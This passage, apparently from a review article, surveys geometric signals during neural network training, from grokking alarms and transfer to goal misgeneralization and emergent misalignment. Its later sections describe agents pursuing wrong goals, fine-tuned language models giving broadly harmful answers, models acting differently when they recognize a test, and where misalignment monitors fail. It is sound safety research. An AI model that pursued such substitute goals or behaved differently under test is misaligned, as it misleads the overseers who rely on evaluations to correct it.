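Two numbers summarize the eigenvalues of this matrix. Their variance, which Hennick and Corlouer call the *spectral heat capacity*, is the alarm. Their participation ratio measures how many independent patterns the changes follow. If the losses of four probe examples fluctuate independently with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so their variance is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the four losses instead rise and fall together by the same amounts, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so their variance is 3 and the participation ratio is 1.

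This participation ratio uses the same formula as the one for representations, but it counts patterns of change across examples, so it can fall while the representations keep the same dimension. It may also change at a different time from the heat capacity. If the participation ratio rises first, many patterns are changing at once before one becomes dominant. If the heat capacity rises first, a single pattern dominates from the start and others appear later.

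The theory behind the alarm comes from physics, where some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. The name for this is *critical slowing down*. Picture a ball resting at the bottom of a valley. If the valley has curvature k and x is the ball's distance from the bottom, the ball returns at the rate

dx/dt = −kx,

so its recovery time is proportional to 1/k. If random kicks of strength σ keep disturbing it, the variance of its position settles at σ²/(2k). When the valley flattens to a tenth of its former curvature, both the recovery time and the variance grow tenfold. In a neural network, the random choice of training examples supplies the kicks, and the larger fluctuations should show up in the losses.

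A gradual transition of this kind gives warning because the valley has to flatten before the ball can leave it. An abrupt transition may give no warning, because if a second, deeper valley lies behind a ridge, the first can stay just as steep until a random kick sends the ball over. The variance then doesn't grow beforehand. Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks left their one-feature state this way.

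Hennick and Corlouer prove that their alarm gives early warning of gradual transitions. For one type of abrupt transition, they argue less formally that a network may find a narrow path to a better solution and start along it, making the losses fluctuate together before it has moved far enough to improve. They observed this in deep linear networks. Strictly speaking, the alarm then detects the start of the transition rather than predicting it.

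They tested the method in four settings:

- deep linear networks, which learn features one at a time;
- the formation of induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time;
- grokking;
- *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully much more broadly.

The alarm worked in these settings without any tuning, and it takes little compute because it only requires running the network on the probe examples. The settings are more varied than those for any of the other detectors, and they include emergent misalignment, which matters most for safety. However, in each case the researchers knew that a transition would occur and could check the signal against its known position. Such tests can show that an alarm comes early, but not how often it would go off during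 an ordinary run. Losses can also begin to move together while a network learns a skill gradually, without any transition.

Choosing the probe examples is a harder problem, which Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge. The method can't detect a change in behaviour that doesn't affect the loss on any probe example. A small random sample of sums covers nearly everything a modular addition network does, but a language model does too many things for any small random sample to cover, so someone has to decide in advance which behaviours to watch. A set of arithmetic questions, for example, would probably reveal little about emergent misalignment. The same limit applies to any detector that relies on the network's behaviour on chosen inputs, and it becomes more serious if the alarm is supposed to reveal unwanted goals.

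### Losing the rule again

A network that has grokked can later lose its ability to generalize, which Prakash and Martin (2026) call *anti-grokking* in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its test accuracy.

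Their main signal requires only the weights. They take the weight matrix W of a layer, shuffle its entries at random, and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW / N, where N is the number of rows. For a large matrix of unrelated random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues lie between

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²,

where M is the number of columns and is no larger than N. For a square matrix with variance 1, the upper limit is 4. An eigenvalue clearly above the limit counts as a *correlation trap*.

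Shuffling the weights destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps their values, so traps can come only from unusual values, such as a few very large weights or a shift that all the weights share. In the MNIST network, neither hidden layer had any traps before grokking or at peak accuracy. By the end, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. With a little weight decay, the first layer had only two and the second had one, and test accuracy dropped very slightly.

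A second signal is the exponent α in a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues of the *unshuffled* weights, where the density of eigenvalues of size λ falls as λ^(−α). This exponent differs from alpha-ReQ and decreases as alpha-ReQ increases. If alpha-ReQ is a, then α = 1 + 1/a. Prakash and Martin expect the best generalization at α = 2 and overfitting below it. In the MNIST network, α averaged over the two layers fell from 4.0 before grokking to 2.9 at the end of the grokking phase and 1.1 after the collapse. A lower α means that fewer directions dominate this part of the spectrum, so the weights were more concentrated after the collapse, when the network generalized worse.

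The exponent was of little use as an early warning. It fell below 2 just after test accuracy dropped, but in the modular addition network it rose during the collapse instead. The traps appeared at about the same time as the decline in both networks. Three other measures of progress, including activation sparsity (the share of units that are nearly inactive), tracked the earlier phases but did not clearly mark the collapse.

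In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) added a GPT-2-style transformer and repeated the MNIST experiment ten times, shuffling each layer 50 times at every checkpoint. Traps again appeared as test accuracy declined. In one MNIST run, the second layer already had an eigenvalue of about 6.3 just before the collapse, so some warning may be possible.

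They also found that a trap can be harmless or even useful. They estimated a trap's influence without data by feeding random inputs to the network and measuring how much its outputs changed when they suppressed the trap. This ranked the traps in the same order as a test with real inputs. But a large influence can be good or bad, and only labelled examples can show whether removing the trap helps. Suppressing traps improved generalization more than an equally large change to the biggest weights. OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B also contain many traps, but whether they do harm is unknown.

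A method that needs no data is mainly useful to outsiders who have only the finished weights. It may also apply to few real training runs, because the MNIST network, unlike a language model, saw each example two million times, and its initial weights were eight times larger than usual.

### Runs that rounding errors can change

Rounding also limits how well any early alarm can predict grokking. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found that such differences can decide whether a run groks.

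Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic and counted a run as grokked if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. Each comparison used two runs with the same initial weights, training data and order of examples. Changing only the number of CPU threads, which changes the order of additions, reversed whether the run grokked in 49 of 300 cases. Moving from a CPU to a GPU reversed it in 19 of 100. The reversals went in both directions, with no detectable change in the overall share of runs that grokked.

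An alarm that has to predict the outcome before the rounding differences are large enough to measure will make the same prediction for both runs in a pair. If the outcomes differ, one of those predictions is wrong. The outcomes differed in 49 of the 300 pairs, so at least 49 of the 600 predictions, or 8%, would be wrong however good the measure was. A later alarm could avoid some of these errors, but it would give less warning.

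The result also weakens conclusions from single runs. Ootani first saw three striking effects in individual runs, including one in which graphics processors seemed to suppress grokking, but all three disappeared with more random starts. Golwala tested different moduli, network depths and amounts of training data with one run per setting, so the long leads in some tests and the lack of a lead in others could change on another machine.

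## When stronger compression predicts worse transfer to new data

Several studies have found that networks with more compact representations do worse at transfer, which means reusing a trained network for a different task. For example, a developer might take a network that has learned to recognize ten kinds of object and use its representations to tell a hundred other kinds apart. Developers often reuse networks this way, but grokking experiments don't test for it, because they evaluate a network on held-out entries from the same table as its training data.

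### Similar accuracy, different transfer

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou and colleagues looked for measures that need only familiar data to predict how well a network's representations will work for unseen classes. They trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, using five types of network and two optimizers. For each combination, they tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, with three random starts. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images and 88–95% of the test images correctly.

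They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last-layer representations to recognize the classes of CIFAR-100, which do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. In some experiments they used ImageNet classes instead.

Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy differed greatly in how well the probes worked, and CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences only weakly and inconsistently. The task-relevant dimension D_eff, the utility Ψ_eff and the participation ratio within each class predicted them much better, with lower values associated with worse transfer. This held across network types and sizes, for both optimizers, and when the researchers computed the measures on the training images. Numerical rank and neural collapse showed the same trend less consistently.

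Ansuini and colleagues had found that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer tended to have higher test accuracy. The two findings are compatible because this one comes from tests on the original classes and the other from tests on new classes.

The new finding doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar data. When Chou and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog or other corruptions, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance, though not always a good one. Untrained networks have a very high dimension but generalize badly, so the finding applies only to networks that have already learned their task about equally well.

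The study also compared finished networks with one another and did not follow any single network as it compressed, so it does not yet show that compression during training predicts worse transfer.

### Choosing between published models

Chou and colleagues then studied 20 publicly available image models from the software library PyTorch. Each comes with an older and a newer set of trained weights, and the newer set has higher accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers predicted that a set would transfer better if both its D_eff and Ψ_eff were clearly higher, and made no prediction if the measures disagreed or the differences were within the margin of error. They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

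For example, newer weights for a small RegNet model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, while D_eff fell from 11.35 to 9.19. Probe accuracy fell from 88% to 79% on flowers and from 40% to 23% on aircraft.

The two measures predicted the better set of weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while ImageNet accuracy did so in 40 (32%). These counts cover the 14 models in Chou and colleagues' table, each compared on nine datasets, although they refer to 15 models. They report a higher figure for ImageNet accuracy, 37.22%, which seems to cover all 20 models because it equals 67 out of 180.

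The result is less impressive when compared with always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The measures predicted better transfer for the older weights in 13 of the 14 models, so their entire advantage over this rule comes from one model, a WideResNet. Its newer weights had the higher D_eff and transferred better to eight of the nine datasets. Eight of the 14 models are versions of RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent. For the three vision transformers, the measures were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

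D_eff and Ψ_eff were not special either. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right in 62–76% of cases.

The training recipe could explain much of this pattern. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared networks trained on ImageNet with different loss functions and regularizers. Many of these raised ImageNet accuracy, but the resulting representations separated the classes more strongly and transferred substantially worse. The newer PyTorch weights often come from such changes in recipe. A geometric measure might therefore reflect the recipe, which might affect transfer in some other way. This problem affects the CIFAR-10 experiments less, but their learning rate and weight decay also varied.

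The disadvantage mostly disappears when the whole network is fine-tuned. When Chou and colleagues trained all the weights on flowers or cars, the older and newer sets reached similar accuracy, although the older set sometimes learned faster at first. The 2020 study also found that the loss function made little difference after full fine-tuning.

### Shortcut features

Chou and colleagues suggest that strongly compressed networks depend on too few features. They connect this to *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data. For example, a network may recognize cows by the grass around them and then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. They interpret a low D_eff as a sign that the network uses few features, and a low Ψ_eff as a sign that it uses them inefficiently.

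They did not test this explanation. A direct test would be to plant a known shortcut in the training images and check whether networks that use it have a lower D_eff than networks that don't.

D_eff may also be unable to identify shortcuts, because it counts the ways images of the same class differ. A network that recognized cows only by body shape could have a D_eff as low as one that relied only on grass. A low value suggests that the network has dropped many of these differences, but it doesn't show whether the network has kept the right features.

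A network can transfer poorly even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. For example, it can tell cats from trucks by sensible features that are of little use for telling flower species apart.

### The tunnel effect

Representations also become more compact from one layer to the next, and transfer can suffer here too. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on every layer of image classifiers. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the *tunnel*, added little accuracy but reduced the numerical rank of the representations to about the number of classes.

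They then trained probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, probes on the last layer before the tunnel were the most accurate. Inside the tunnel, accuracy on the new classes fell along with the rank.

Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, and their accuracy on new classes began to drop at a later layer. Making a fully connected network deeper only made the tunnel longer. Both results fit the idea that a network builds the features its task requires and uses the remaining layers to discard everything else.

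In the 19-layer network, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps and stayed low. Measuring it once per pass through the data could have missed the entire fall. A low rank in those layers is therefore weak evidence of what the network learns during the rest of training.

The tunnel effect is common but not universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and tested each on eight datasets with new classes. They divided probe accuracy at the second-to-last layer by probe accuracy at the best layer. Averaged over the datasets, this ratio was below 80%, which they call a strong tunnel, in 39 networks and at least 95% in only four.

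More training classes, higher image resolution and data augmentation all weakened the effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, for instance, raised the average share from 64% to 78%. Most of the widely used ImageNet models they tested had no tunnel, but every network they trained on CIFAR had one. They warn against drawing general conclusions from such small datasets, which applies to the controlled experiments by Chou and colleagues because those all used networks trained on CIFAR-10.

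Large pretrained models may show a related pattern. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best layer to probe is earlier when the new data are less like the pretraining data.

### Neural collapse and new classes

Neural collapse is the extreme case of compression within classes, and Hui and colleagues use an example to show how it could harm transfer. Suppose a network learns only to separate animals from objects, using images from ten classes, five of each type. If its representations collapse completely, even for new images, every image lands on one of two points. A readout assigns only one class to each point, so it can correctly predict at most two of the ten classes, and its accuracy can't exceed 20%.

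A less extreme version of the experiment trained a network to sort eight CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects. Copies of the network saved at different points in training were then fine-tuned to recognize all eight classes. The copies whose representations of the training images had collapsed more were less accurate after fine-tuning. The same happened with handwritten digits grouped into odd and even.

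This is the evidence on transfer that comes closest to a signal over training time. But the more collapsed copies had probably also trained for longer, which could make a network harder to fine-tune for reasons other than collapse.

An experiment in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) gives some support for a causal link between stronger compression and worse transfer. It compared two VGG networks that were identical except that one was trained with an extra loss term, which pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour. The network with the extra term collapsed less and transferred better.

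The full method also changed other parts of the network. It reduced the average probe error on eight new datasets from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG, but only from 49.4% to 47.7% for a ResNet and hardly at all for a small vision transformer. Replacing the usual activation normalization made a difference of ten percentage points in VGG, so much of VGG's gain may not come from the added term.

But layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting images that belonged to none of the training classes. Tight clusters leave more empty space between them, where unfamiliar images can stand out.

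Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found that collapse helps transfer. In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, they showed in theory and experiments that collapse can carry over to classes the network has never seen. Images of a new class then also form a cluster, and a few labelled examples are enough to locate it. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), the theory requires many training classes and many examples of each.

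The number of classes probably explains much of the disagreement. When two classes collapse completely, their means differ along a single direction. With a thousand classes, the means can span 999 directions, which leaves far more room to represent new data. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also places the conflict between collapse and transfer in tests like that of Hui and colleagues, where a network trained on broad categories must then separate the finer ones within them. The paper describes collapse in the final layer as compatible with good transfer from a large dataset to smaller ones.

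Collapse may also matter only in certain directions. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that learning new classes from a few examples requires each class's image representations to be compact only along the directions that separate the classes, and that they can vary widely in other directions without harm.

### Why the sign reverses

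Discarding a direction removes whatever noise it contains, but also any information that a later task might need. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out this trade-off for a simple model. It learns a set of directions from unlabelled data, keeps m of them, and then fits a linear rule to n labelled examples of a new task. In the simplest case, where all directions have equal variance and m is smaller than n, their formula for the expected squared error on new examples reduces to

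(σ² + B) / (1 − m/n).

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, and B is how strongly the task depends on the discarded directions. Keeping fewer directions leaves fewer parameters to estimate, which makes the denominator larger and lowers the error. But B rises if the task depends on a direction that was discarded.

The table shows the error for a layer with 100 directions and label noise of 1.

| Labelled examples | Does the task need discarded directions? | Keep all 100 | Keep 10 |
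|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| 200 | Yes (B = 2 after discarding) | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| 2,000 | No | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 | Yes (B = 2 after discarding) | 1.05 | 3.02 |

With 200 examples, the same compression almost halves the error on one task and raises it by more than half on the other. With 2,000 examples, compression can reduce the error only slightly, but it can still raise it as much as it did with 200.

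In the full model, some directions have more variance than others, and the learner has to estimate these directions from the unlabelled data. Strong compression works best when unlabelled data are plentiful and labelled data are scarce. If both are scarce, the learner can't identify which directions to keep, so it should keep them all. More compression is better when labels are noisier, and less is better when the task depends little on the highest-variance directions.

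Njaradi and colleagues found partly similar behaviour in Pythia language models. They kept only the strongest directions of the representations and trained probes to classify texts as positive or negative. With 2,000 labelled examples, the models with more pretraining benefited from stronger compression. With many more examples, keeping more directions was always better. With only about 100, the best number of directions was high again, which they attribute to a weak match between the task and the models' strongest directions.

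Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) prove in *Beyond Task Success* that if compression gives two inputs the same representation, no later readout can give them different answers. They also compared nine pairs of networks with almost equal performance on their original CIFAR-100 task. One network in each pair had an additional training objective that preserved distinctions likely to matter later. On new tasks with few labelled examples, these networks scored an average of 0.17 higher than their counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

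Real networks rarely give two different inputs exactly the same representation. More often, a distinction shrinks until a probe needs many examples to detect it. This fits another result from Meng and colleagues, in which preserving distinctions improved scores on related new tasks by 0.17 when labels were scarce but by only 0.02 when they were plentiful. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

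Whether compression helps therefore depends on which distinctions the new data require. New photographs of the original ten classes require the same distinctions as the training images, so discarding the others does no harm and can reduce noise. The same is true of corrupted photographs with unchanged labels, which may be why ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on them. New classes can depend on distinctions that the original classes did not require, and compression may have discarded these.

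The standard grokking experiments can't show whether compression hurts transfer to other tasks, because every test question follows the same rule as the training data. A network could lose information about its inputs that it would need for a different operation on the same numbers, and its test accuracy would still be 100%.

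## Whether geometry can warn that a model is learning the wrong goal

A network that has learned the wrong goal can still do well on the usual tests, because they resemble its training. A signal from inside the network would therefore be especially valuable. But the number of dimensions its representations use is a poor signal, because two networks with different goals can have representations of exactly the same shape.

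### The agent that ran to the right

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent had learned a rule, "run to the right", so a memorization detector would not flag it. If compression marks the discovery of a rule, even a perfect detector based on compression would miss that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

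Later experiments checked more carefully whether such agents are competent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses *distinguishing levels*, where the intended goal and a likely substitute require different behaviour. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The distinguishing levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. Agents that scored low on distinguishing levels still seemed to have enough skill to pursue the substitute goal.

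The goals that agents learn by mistake can also be quite consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. An agent trained to reach a red cross might be pursuing red things, crosses or only red crosses. To find out, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs with 100 attempts each, and recorded which object it reached first. They then gave each object a score such that

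probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

A difference of 1 means that the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since each training maze had only one object.

Shape generally mattered more to the agents than colour. Training history also mattered, because agents trained on two goals in a row still valued features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and the new feature less. Swapping the order of the goals could significantly change their preferences. Two agents can therefore do equally well on their final task and still pursue different things elsewhere.

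### The coin and the wall

A small example shows what the dimension of a representation can reveal about a goal. Let c be the agent's distance from the coin and w its distance from the right-hand wall, both rescaled to have variance 1. Suppose the network represents them as

z = a·c·u + b·w·v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of activations, and a and b set how strongly the network encodes each distance. A network that encodes only the coin has b = 0, and one that encodes only the wall has a = 0.

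In the training levels the coin is always at the wall, so c = w and the formula becomes z = c(a·u + b·v). For any a and b, all the points lie on one line and the participation ratio is 1, so no measure of dimension on these levels can distinguish the networks.

Now suppose the coin and the wall vary independently. The covariance matrix has the eigenvalues a² and b², so the participation ratio is

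(a² + b²)² / (a⁴ + b⁴).

It is 2 for a network that encodes both equally, but still 1 for each of the other two networks. The table adds a third set of levels, in which only the coin moves.

| What the network encodes | Training levels | Coin and wall vary independently | Only the coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall only | 1 | 1 | No variation |
| Both equally | 1 | 2 | 1 |

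The coin-only and wall-only networks have the same value in the middle column because one network's representations are a rotated copy of the other's. A rotation R turns the covariance matrix C into R C Rᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so effective rank and alpha-ReQ are also equal. The two-neighbour estimate is equal too, because rotation preserves the distances between points.

The participation ratio also can't show which feature a network encodes more strongly when it encodes both. The ratio is 1.47 whether the network encodes the coin twice as strongly as the wall or the reverse. If the weaker encoding has a tenth of the strength of the stronger one, the ratio is 1.02, so a weak encoding of the intended goal would barely raise the ratio above 1.

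Dimension can still show that something has changed. If a network gradually replaces the coin with the wall, its participation ratio on independent levels rises from 1 to 2 and then falls back to 1. But correcting a wrong goal produces the same rise and fall. The change would also be small in a real agent. If the agent used 30 equally strong directions to represent platforms, monsters, its own speed and the coin, adding the wall would raise the participation ratio from 30 to 31, and then dropping the coin would return it to 30.

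The last column does separate the two networks. If a network ignores the coin, its representations all fall on one point when only the coin moves. But this test requires someone to think of both candidate goals and build levels in which only one of them varies at a time. It also shows only what the network encodes, since an agent could track the coin and still run for the wall. To find out whether the coin affects the agent's decisions, a researcher would have to locate the coin direction u, change the activations along it and see whether the agent changes course.

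Anyone who has levels with a movable coin can also watch where the agent runs. Measuring the representations helps only when behaviour is hard to test or misleading, for example because a model acts differently when it recognizes a test.

The example assumes that the network would need the same number of directions to encode either goal. If wrong goals tended to need fewer directions than intended ones, a low dimension would be weak statistical evidence that the network had learned a wrong goal, though it could not identify the goal.

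### Whether the wrong goal is the simpler one

No published study appears to have tracked the dimension of an agent's representations while the agent learned a wrong goal. In the closest test, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measures the complexity of the solution in weight space. The experiments trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training levels and anywhere on the grid in the rest.

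The mouse typically went through three phases. It first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The middle phase resembles the CoinRun agent's mistake, and it lasted a long time even though most of the training levels penalized it. In earlier work where the cheese was always in the corner, agents learned to go to the corner and kept doing so when researchers moved the cheese.

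The measure of complexity was the *local learning coefficient*, written λ. It describes how much performance suffers when the weights move a little way from their trained values. To estimate it, Elliott and colleagues sampled many nearby settings of the weights and computed

λ ≈ nβ × (average regret of the nearby settings − regret of the trained weights),

where *regret* is the shortfall from the best possible reward, n is a sample size, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours settings with low regret. If many nearby settings work about equally well, λ is low and the solution counts as simple. In a model where every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. It is therefore a kind of dimension, but of the solution in weight space and not of the representations.

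Across 25 runs, λ averaged 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the corner-seeking phase and 329 (85) in the cheese-seeking phase, so the phases differ clearly. In this environment, the wrong goal of seeking the corner was simpler than the intended goal of seeking the cheese.

The theory behind the experiment explains why training might stay with a simple but wrong solution. In an idealized learning process that has seen n episodes, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of

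n × regret + λ × ln n.

A simple solution with higher regret wins at first, and a complex one with lower regret wins later. They tie when

n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

The switch comes after about 20,000 episodes if the two solutions differ by 200 in λ, roughly the gap between the last two phases, and by 0.1 in regret. If they differ by only 0.01 in regret, it comes after about 250,000. If the cheese is always in the corner, both solutions have the same regret on the training levels, and the simpler one remains favored however long training lasts. CoinRun's training levels had the same problem.

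Elliott and colleagues say the precise relation between this idealized process and ordinary training is still unknown. The experiment uses one small grid world, chosen partly because it has only 14,520 possible states, which let them calculate regret exactly. But the result fits Langosco and colleagues' suggestion that a preference for simplicity leads agents to learn wrong goals.

Complexity (λ) rose each time the mouse came closer to the intended behaviour, so simplicity was not a sign of success. Complexity also drifted down late in the final phase, when the behaviour barely changed, so a fall could not be interpreted reliably either. A developer could use λ to recognize the corner-seeking phase only after learning from other runs what value to expect from a mouse that seeks the cheese.

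### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment raises a similar problem in language models. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Later studies produced the same effect with risky financial advice and bad medical advice. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "give risky financial advice", and the broad rule "give harmful advice". A model that learns the broad rule has generalized, but much further than its developers wanted.

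Here too, pressure towards simple solutions may favour the broad rule and so encourage the unwanted generalization. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that models reach broad misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment, as judged by measures of efficiency and stability. The inference is tentative, because an efficient and stable solution need not have low-dimensional representations.

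Zhang and colleagues looked for learning-rate schedules that would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under different schedules, then looked for runs that learned the training data at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent advantages shrank as they scored more answers, and no schedule gave a clear improvement. This fits the idea that training strongly favors the broad solution, but the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

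In most of the other comparisons, misalignment grew steadily as training loss fell. Any geometric warning sign of emergent misalignment therefore has to improve on training loss, which developers already record.

### Overlapping features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that harmful behaviour spreads from one topic to others because the directions a model uses for different features overlap. A language model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Fine-tuning that strengthens one feature therefore also strengthens features with similar directions to some extent. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.3 units along the second.

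They examined five models from three families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Features tied to the data that caused misalignment were closer to harmful features than features tied to harmless data were. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing random examples did. This is fairly good evidence for the account because it includes an intervention, although the removed examples may also have been the most harmful in more obvious ways.

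The account suggests one way in which compression could do harm. If N feature directions share d dimensions, the average squared cosine similarity between them is at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

For 1,000 features, the typical overlap is therefore at least 0.09 in 100 dimensions and at least 0.22 in 20 dimensions. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions forces them closer together, which could make it easier for harmful behaviour to spread. But the bound doesn't determine which features become neighbours, which is where Minegishi and colleagues found a difference. They did not test whether compressed models become misaligned more easily.

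### Signatures that did not hold up

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a geometric signature of emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They used a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Around the time the model became misaligned, the adapter's weights seemed to turn sharply in a new direction.

In a replication from July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's weights v at three steps by computing the cosine similarity between

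v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

The result is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights completely reverse direction.

The model became misaligned, and the measure spiked at step 200 of the first phase. But the spike did not match the rise in harmful answers, and no similar spike appeared in the later phases. The adapter's direction kept fluctuating whether the model was getting better or worse. Gradient size, another proposed signature, was no more useful.

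One weakness is that the paper seems to compare turns in a small adapter with the behaviour of a model that had a much larger one. The study also tested only one model, and it measured turns in the weights instead of dimension. Still, the study shows how fragile results in this area can be. Forty safe examples at first seemed to cure the model almost immediately and protect it from further harm. Most of that protection disappeared once Rao and colleagues made the safe answers as short as the risky ones.

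The small adapter also illustrates the coin-and-wall problem. It has rank 1, so it can change a layer's output along only one direction, whatever the input. The direct change has dimension 1 whether the training advice is risky or safe, so the two changes can differ only in direction and size.

### Predicting where misalignment spreads

Measures of location have done better. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions would get harmful answers after fine-tuning, using only the model from before fine-tuning. They averaged its representations of the training prompts and measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from that average to each of 822 test prompts. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness.

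Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with only −0.07 in the original models. The −0.73 figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer of each model and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. For three of the four training sets, more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, so part of the effect may arise because these prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. This explanation doesn't seem to work for the fourth set, insecure code.

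Zhang and colleagues found something similar by another method. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly each prompt's representation pointed along 150 random directions. These measurements predicted 20–50% of the variation between questions in harmfulness or alignment scores after fine-tuning.

Both methods use information that a count of dimensions discards. If the test prompts rotate relative to the training prompts, every distance between the two groups can change while each group keeps the same dimension. Unlike an alarm, the methods predict where misalignment will spread, not when. Li and colleagues' method also requires a developer to have already identified the harmful training data.

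Their other experiments suggest that a monitor based on a single "misalignment direction", tuned to one kind of bad data, could miss misalignment caused by another. Models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77. Between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so those two directions were practically unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model *more* misaligned.

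### What a warning could still be good for

Changes in dimension might help developers decide when to test what goal a model has learned, even if dimension can't identify the goal. Thorough behavioural tests take a lot of computation. The largest set of questions used by Zhang and colleagues has 1,414 entries with at least 50 answers each, so testing a single version of a model means generating and scoring more than 70,000 answers. Recording one layer's activations on 2,000 fixed inputs requires only 2,000 passes through the network and no scoring. A developer could track the dimension throughout training, save a copy of the model whenever it changed abruptly, and run the full tests only on those copies.

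Such a trigger would not have to be very accurate, since a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary round of tests. But it would have to do better than testing at regular intervals. With 20 rounds of tests in a run of 100,000 steps, regular testing catches a lasting change in goals after 2,500 steps on average. The trigger is useful only if changes in goals tend to coincide with changes in geometry.

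The mouse experiment offers some support, because λ rose rapidly each time the behaviour changed. But regret fell at the same moments, so an ordinary reward curve would have shown the changes without extra work. In the dangerous case, where the cheese is always in the corner, both goals earn the same reward and the mouse may never move on from the simpler one. There would then be no late transition to detect, so the absence of one isn't evidence that the mouse has learned the right goal.

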